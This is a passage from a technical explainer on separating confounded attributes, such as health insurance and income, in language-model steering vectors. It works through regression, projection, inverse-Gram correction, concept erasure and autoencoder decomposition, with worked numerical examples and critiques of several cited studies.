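| Balanced cells, 600 profiles | f_ins | 0.082σ |
| Averaging within income groups, or reweighting | f_ins | 0.069σ |

Removing the income term reduces precision only slightly here, but it does so much more when a cell is nearly empty. Suppose only 5 of 500 Medicaid profiles describe high earners, compared with 495 of the 500 others. Each of those 5 profiles gets a weight of 50, so half of the Medicaid average depends on five unusual profiles. It would be better to drop the high earners and claim only that the vector represents Medicaid among low earners.

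The number of groups to compare within also doubles with each added two-valued attribute. Income, education and residence make 8 groups, and ten such attributes make 1,024, which is more than the number of profiles.

If insurance and income interact, the researcher can keep the vectors for high and low earners separate instead of averaging them. The difference between them estimates the interaction, f_int.

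### Matched pairs

The researcher can also write each profile in two versions that differ only in the insurance statement. This balances everything else in the text, including details she never thought to record. The profiles should still state income and the other main attributes, so that the model is less likely to infer them.

The edited words also need balancing, because "no health insurance" puts a negation on the uninsured side. Half of the pairs could instead contrast "is uninsured" with "is not uninsured", which puts the negation on the insured side.

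*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) compared two ways of making pairs. In the first, only the recorded race changed. In the second, a language model also rewrote any other entries that it classified as affected by race. The experiments used TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables rather than text, to predict urinary tract infections in young children and reoffending among defendants in Florida.

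They computed a vector from each set of pairs and measured unfairness as the average change in the predicted probability between the two records in a pair. Each vector was tested on both tasks:

| Pairs behind the vector | Change in unfairness | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only race changed | −0.154, −0.125, −0.089 and +0.165 | 5.5 percentage points |
| Race and related entries changed | −0.088 to −0.018 in all four tests | 2.0 percentage points |

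The increase of 0.165 came from the defendants' vector on the defendants' own data. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran suggest that changing race alone produces unrealistic records, so the vector also represents how unusual the records are. They note that the two sets of pairs also differed in size and filtering. The pairs also differ in what they measure, since changing only race corresponds to a direct effect, while rewriting the related entries corresponds to a total effect, to the extent that the language model's beliefs about race are correct.

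It is unclear whether any of these vectors isolates race. The same vector shifts both records in a pair, so the difference between their outputs would stay the same if the output were linear, but probabilities are not linear. Two records 0.5 apart in log-odds differ by 12 percentage points when the lower probability is 50%, but by only 2 points when it is 95%. A vector that only made the model more confident could therefore seem to reduce unfairness, and the study has no random-vector control to rule this out.

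### Regression on every attribute

When there are many attributes, the researcher can fit the additive formula directly, since she knows each profile's attributes and only the directions f_k are unknown. She runs a least-squares regression on all the attributes for each coordinate of the activation, which estimates all the directions together, and uses the estimate of f_ins as the steering vector. In the 1,000 profiles, regression on insurance and income recovers f_ins with the same noise as reweighting, 0.069σ.

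Regression does not need a profile in every cell, but empty cells make it riskier. Suppose the set has no uninsured high earners. Regression then estimates f_ins from the low earners, on the assumption that insurance has the same effect on high earners. If that assumption is false, the error cannot be detected from the profiles. Adding an interaction term does not help, because its value could be determined only from the missing profiles.

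### Badly measured attributes

Adjusting for an attribute works only as well as the researcher has measured it. Coding income as "high" or "low" measures it poorly. If the four income groups are equal in size, the 2025 survey rates imply that, among people above twice the poverty level, 52% of the insured and 25% of the uninsured are also above four times that level. Even if insured and uninsured profiles have equal shares of "high earners", the insured profiles could therefore still describe richer people.

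Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder in a regression removes only part of the confounder's influence. Larger samples make the estimate more precise without removing the remaining bias, so the false positive rate can approach 100%.

Suppose the researcher's income labels are wrong at random for 10% of the patients in the 1,000 profiles. The correlation between true and recorded income is then 0.8, and regression on the recorded income gives f_ins + 0.16 f_inc, which leaves 40% of the contamination in place. Labels can be wrong even when the researcher wrote the profiles, because the relevant income is the one the model represents. The model might represent a dental office manager as having a higher income than the one on her label.

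### Attributes that nobody measured

In *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, Press (2025) tested regression with a deliberately implausible hypothesis, that drinking alcohol leads people to inhale substances such as glue, petrol and spray paint. Using data from a US survey of 56,705 people, Press adjusted for income, education, health insurance, urban or rural residence and several other variables.

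Each extra drinking day a week was still associated with 9% to 23% more use, a statistically significant association for all 11 inhalants. After Press also adjusted for marijuana, hallucinogen and cigarette use, the association remained significant for three. Press suspects that much of it is due to traits such as thrill-seeking, which the original controls captured poorly.

Press then simulated people whose answers are all noisy copies of one hidden trait. No answer affects another, and each pair of answers has correlation r. With k − 1 controls, the false effect of one answer on another was about 3r/k in log-odds, or 0.05 for r = 0.15 and eight controls.

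This formula probably understates the problem. The code printed in the paper appears to fit the regressions without an intercept, although an ordinary analysis would include one. With an intercept, the false effect is roughly 4r/(1 + (k − 1)r), or 0.27 in the same example. Press used the same code for the survey, so the percentages for individual inhalants are also uncertain.

The insurance vector could have the same problem if the model forms a general impression of how well off a patient is, and insurance, income, education and residence are all noisy signs of it. Let f_stat be the direction for that impression, which takes two equally common values. If every pair of signs has correlation r, adjusting for k − 1 other signs leaves √r/(1 + (k − 1)r) of f_stat in the insurance vector. For r = 0.15, this is 0.39 with no controls, 0.27 with three and 0.18 with eight, so eight controls remove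 only slightly more than half of the f_stat component.

A researcher who writes her own prompts can randomise the target attribute, unlike a survey researcher. She writes complete profiles that don't mention insurance, then assigns the insurance statement by coin toss. Apart from chance differences, every other attribute in the text is then equally common in both groups, whether or not anyone recorded it. The groups differ systematically only in the insurance statement and what the model infers from it. Randomising will produce some odd profiles, but it protects against unmeasured attributes better than a longer list of controls does.

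### Making one vector perpendicular to another

If the researcher has only the finished vectors, she might subtract from the insurance vector its projection onto the income vector. This works if the income vector contains only the income direction and the true directions for insurance and income are perpendicular. For example, if the insurance vector is f_ins + 0.4 f_inc, subtracting its projection onto f_inc leaves f_ins.

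It fails if the income vector comes from the same unbalanced profiles, because that vector contains insurance. The two vectors are

v_ins = f_ins + 0.4 f_inc

v_inc = 0.4 f_ins + f_inc

Their dot product is 0.8 and the squared length of v_inc is 1.16, so the projection of v_ins onto v_inc is 0.69 v_inc. Subtracting it gives

v_ins − 0.69 v_inc = 0.72 (f_ins − 0.4 f_inc)

The error is as large as before relative to f_ins, but has the opposite sign. Steering Luis towards having insurance would make the model treat him as poorer instead of richer. The most obvious check is the cosine with the contaminated income vector, which is exactly zero, so the correction looks perfect.

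Subtracting a smaller amount gives the right answer:

v_ins − 0.4 v_inc = 0.84 f_ins

The 0.4 is the income gap in the table of profiles. It can't be calculated from the vectors, because their cosine of 0.69 could also arise from balanced profiles if the model's own directions for insurance and income overlapped that much. In that case, the right amount to subtract would be zero.

For several attributes, the researcher can write the gaps as a matrix and invert it. This gives the same directions as regressing the activations on all the attributes and has the same weaknesses, but it is useful when only the vectors and the attribute table were saved, not the activations.

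### The inverse-Gram correction

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar projection to many vectors at once. The researchers wanted to make answers about climate emphasise one of four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. To get the vector for each value, they prompted the model with a persona that holds it, then subtracted the average activation under a neutral prompt from the average under the persona prompt.

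They scale the vectors to length 1 and make them the columns of a matrix D. The Gram matrix, G = DᵀD, contains the cosine of every pair. If w lists the desired strength for each value, ordinary steering adds Dw to the activation, and the corrected version adds

D G⁻¹ w

The dot product of this addition with each original vector equals that vector's strength in w, so requesting social justice alone adds nothing along the other three vectors.

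This guarantee applies to the measured vectors, which may be contaminated. With only an insurance vector and an income vector, requesting insurance alone produces the perpendicular vector from the previous example, but with a different length. Applying the correction to v_ins and v_inc therefore gives a multiple of f_ins − 0.4 f_inc.

This is because G⁻¹ corrects for the mixing twice. Let A be the matrix that mixed the true directions, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. If the true directions are perpendicular and have length 1, each entry of G is a dot product of two mixed vectors, so G is proportional to A². Undoing the mixing requires A⁻¹, but G⁻¹ is proportional to A⁻². The inverse square root, G^(−1/2), would recover f_ins, but only if the true directions are perpendicular and equally long.

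Pan and colleagues tested the correction on 200 questions with Llama-3.2-3B. They used a judge model to pick whether the steered or unsteered answer emphasized a value more, so steering had no effect if the steered answer was picked 50% of the time.

| Vectors | Target value | Other values | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Difference in means, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
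| First principal component | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7 |
| First principal component, corrected | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 |

The correction more than doubled the difference for both kinds of vector. It also helped by 2.4 to 4.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Prompting for the value scored 16.9 on the same 200 questions, not significantly different from 14.0.

For difference in means, however, most of the improvement came from the other values falling below 50%. They were already close to 50% without the correction, so there was little measurable spillover to remove. On duties to future generations, the corrected vector had a positive score of 2.7 even though steering didn't increase the emphasis on that value (48.8%).

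Some fall in the other values is natural, because an answer with more about justice has less room for costs. But when Pan and colleagues put the personas in the prompt, the target value rose by 2.20 points out of 10 and the others fell by only 0.32 on average. With the corrected vectors, the other values were as far below 50% as the target was above it, which looks like overcorrection.

A shared component could explain the pattern. Pan and colleagues attribute most of the similarity between their vectors to a general tendency to be opinionated. Suppose each vector is the sum of its own value's direction and a common part s, where s and the value directions are all perpendicular to one another, and every pair of vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.75. For each unit of the target value, the corrected vector then contains only 0.1 s, but it also contains −0.3 of each of the other three values,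 so it pushes against them.

Replacing the neutral prompt with one for an opinionated persona that holds none of the four values might avoid this, because much of s would cancel in the subtraction.

Pan and colleagues also suggest adding vectors for any attribute that steering should not change. The insurance researcher could add vectors for income, education and residence. She would first need clean vectors for these attributes, and if she has balanced profiles to compute them from, she can also use those profiles to compute a clean insurance vector.

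### Training vectors to be perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust all the vectors together instead of correcting one at a time. They start from vectors that, for yes-or-no labels, point in the same direction as a difference in means. They then minimise

fit to the labelled activations + α × (sum of squared departures from perpendicularity)

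where a larger α pushes the vectors harder towards right angles.

Adjusting both vectors works in the insurance example, where v_ins and v_inc lean towards each other equally. Turning each one back by the same angle until they are perpendicular recovers f_ins and f_inc. But many other pairs are also perpendicular, such as f_ins − 0.4 f_inc and 0.4 f_ins + f_inc, so if one vector is more contaminated than the other, turning both equally gives the wrong pair.

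The experiments used image classifiers, mainly with photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes. The vectors became almost perpendicular, and detection of the attributes fell only slightly overall. It improved for some attributes and declined for others, most for "young". Since the attributes were naturally correlated in the test photographs too, good detection is weak evidence of isolation.

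Steering gives better evidence. Adding the original necktie vector to a face also added a moustache or glasses, while the adjusted vector added only the necktie in the published examples. In a controlled test, Erogullari and colleagues put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also put a white box on half of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The classifier learned to use the timestamp as a sign of blond hair.

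Removing the original timestamp vector helped slightly on photographs with timestamps but substantially reduced accuracy on clean ones. Removing the adjusted vector worked well on both. This is good evidence that removing a mixed direction can damage other information, and that using perpendicular vectors can limit the damage. Timestamps and white boxes are unrelated, so it is natural to assume that their directions are perpendicular. But insurance and income are related in the text that language models learn from, and making their vectors perpendicular could remove a real overlap.

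### Erasing a concept

Some methods aim to delete a concept from the activations altogether. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a single linear edit. For a yes-or-no label, the edit is

h′ = h − v × (vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where v is the difference in means, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how far each activation leans towards the insured group, allowing for how activations vary in general.

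After the edit, the two groups have the same average, so no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. Ordinary projection along v achieves this too, but LEACE changes the activations less on average. In the 1,000 profiles, without noise, it has this effect:

| Patient | Insurance and income before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insured high earner | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.8) |
| Insured low earner | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.2) |
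| Uninsured high earner | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.2) |
| Uninsured low earner | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) |

The edit makes the insurance coordinate the same for everyone, but it also makes insured patients look poorer and uninsured patients look richer. The guarantee requires this change to the income coordinate because income predicts insurance in these profiles, and a classifier could still guess insurance from income if that coordinate were unchanged.

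An auditor who wants decisions to be unrelated to insurance, even through income, may accept this change to income, but a researcher who wants advice to ignore insurance and still consider what a patient can afford should not. The researcher could leave income unchanged by computing v, μ and Σ from balanced profiles. Income would then still predict insurance among real patients, because no edit can both leave income intact and make insurance unpredictable when the two are correlated.

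Older methods train a classifier for the concept, remove the direction of its weights, and repeat until no new classifier can predict the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such classifiers are likely to use features other than the concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removal can then leave part of the concept behind and, in the worst case, destroy everything the model needs for its task.

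In the insurance example, suppose the first classifier has the weights f_ins + 0.12 f_inc from the earlier comparison. Removing that direction leaves mostly income, which a second classifier can still use to predict insurance, and removing its direction deletes the remaining income information. LEACE avoids this repetition, but it still removes part of whatever co-varies with the label in the data used to compute v.

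### Weighting texts by the model's answers

The weighted method of Cyberey and colleagues replaces the researcher's labels with the model's own probabilities. For gender, each text x gets the score

s_x = P(female answer) − P(male answer)

Texts with scores above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 form the male group, and the rest are neutral. The method subtracts the average neutral activation from every activation, then averages the female and male groups separately, using the scores as weights. It scales both averages to length 1 and subtracts one from the other.

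Cyberey and colleagues measured how strongly a text's position along each vector correlates with s_x. The correlation was higher for the weighted vector than for the difference-in-means vector in six of eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.98 for the weighted vector and 0.84 for difference in means, and removing the weighted vector cut the bias score to 0.32, compared with 0.60 for difference in means. In Ministral-8B, the correlation was 0.95 for both, and the difference-in-means vector worked slightly better.

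These results help predict and reduce bias in the model's answers, but they don't measure whether the vector isolates the target concept. The model's answers may depend on co-varying attributes, in which case the weights favour texts where those attributes are strongest.

For example, suppose the model scores patients for insurance at 0.9 for insured high earners, 0.1 for insured low earners, −0.1 for uninsured high earners and −0.9 for uninsured low earners. With these weights, high earners contribute 95% of the insured average and 5% of the uninsured average. If the neutral average lies halfway between the two groups, the vector becomes f_ins + 0.91 f_inc.

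| Vector | Income component | Correlation with the model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pure insurance direction | 0 | 0.87 |
| Difference in means | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Weighted difference | 0.91 | 0.999 |

Here the vector most contaminated by co-varying attributes has the highest correlation. It best describes how the model predicts insurance, even though every other vector describes insurance itself more accurately.

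### Splitting a vector into parts

Hiramatsu and colleagues try to separate a difference in means without deciding beforehand which attributes it might contain. Their method has four steps:

1. Pair each activation from the texts with the concept with the most similar activation from the other texts, and subtract.
2. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It represents each one as a combination of a few of 16 learned directions.
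3. Steer with each direction and have a language model describe what changed.
4. Keep the directions that have distinct, relevant descriptions and produce the described effect.

The method was applied to medical questions and answers, compared with general instructions, and to unsafe answers, compared with safe ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the medical vector included parts for clinical treatment, references to research, immunology and frequent use of the word "patients". An ordinary difference in means for "medicine" would combine all of these into one vector.

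To measure consistency, they steered the model on 128 instructions and compared descriptions of the most prominent new concept in each answer. For the medical vectors, the average cosine similarity between descriptions was 0.14 to 0.21 for difference in means and 0.33 to 0.46 for the parts. The parts were also more consistent on average in three of the four tests with unsafe answers. Singular value decomposition, a much older way to find the main directions in data, gave similar scores but different parts. Filtering explains some of the improvement, because random differences also became more consistent when filtered.

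However, a direction that always raised insurance and income together would also get consistent descriptions, so consistency does not show that a direction isolates one concept. If the two always changed together in the extraction set, training would not lead the autoencoder to separate them. The parts also varied somewhat with the random starting point and the number of directions. Language models made nearly all the judgements. The method could still help a researcher discover contaminants she had not thought of, which she could then balance in new profiles.

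The pairing step alone might help with insurance. In the 1,000 profiles, the uninsured patient most similar to an insured high earner is usually another high earner, provided that income affects the activations more than noise does. Averaging the paired differences would then give f_ins without income labels. With thousands of noisy coordinates, the pairs may not match on income, so the researcher should check how often they do.

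### Correcting answers without a vector

Separating the attributes may be unnecessary if the aim is a better prediction. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) used language models to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient had each of 16 diseases for which gender should not matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping one gender word changed 9.7% to 53.5% of the predictions, depending on the disease.

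Their method measures the model's preference for "Yes" or "No" at an early and a late layer. If the preferred answer is the same at both layers and the preference has grown enough, the method raises the probability of that answer. If an early preference for "Yes" has not grown enough, the method lowers the probability of "Yes". In all other cases, including when the preferred answer differs between the layers, it makes no change. The method changes only the scores of the answer words and doesn't require matched pairs or a list of suspected attributes.

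The method corrected 17.7% of wrong answers and made 1.3% of correct ones wrong. On the same 70% of the documents, it gained a net 146 correct answers, compared with 3 for a steering vector built from contrasting prompts and 19 for FairSteer, which steers only when a probe detects bias. After the correction, swapping the gender word changed 38.0% of the hypertension answers, down from 53.5%, and 21.5% of the diabetes answers, down from 35.1%.

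These are worthwhile improvements, but more than a third of the hypertension answers still depended on a single word. Researchers also can't use the method to answer the question about Luis, because it can make a diagnosis less sensitive to irrelevant details but doesn't produce an insurance direction that they could add to his profile.
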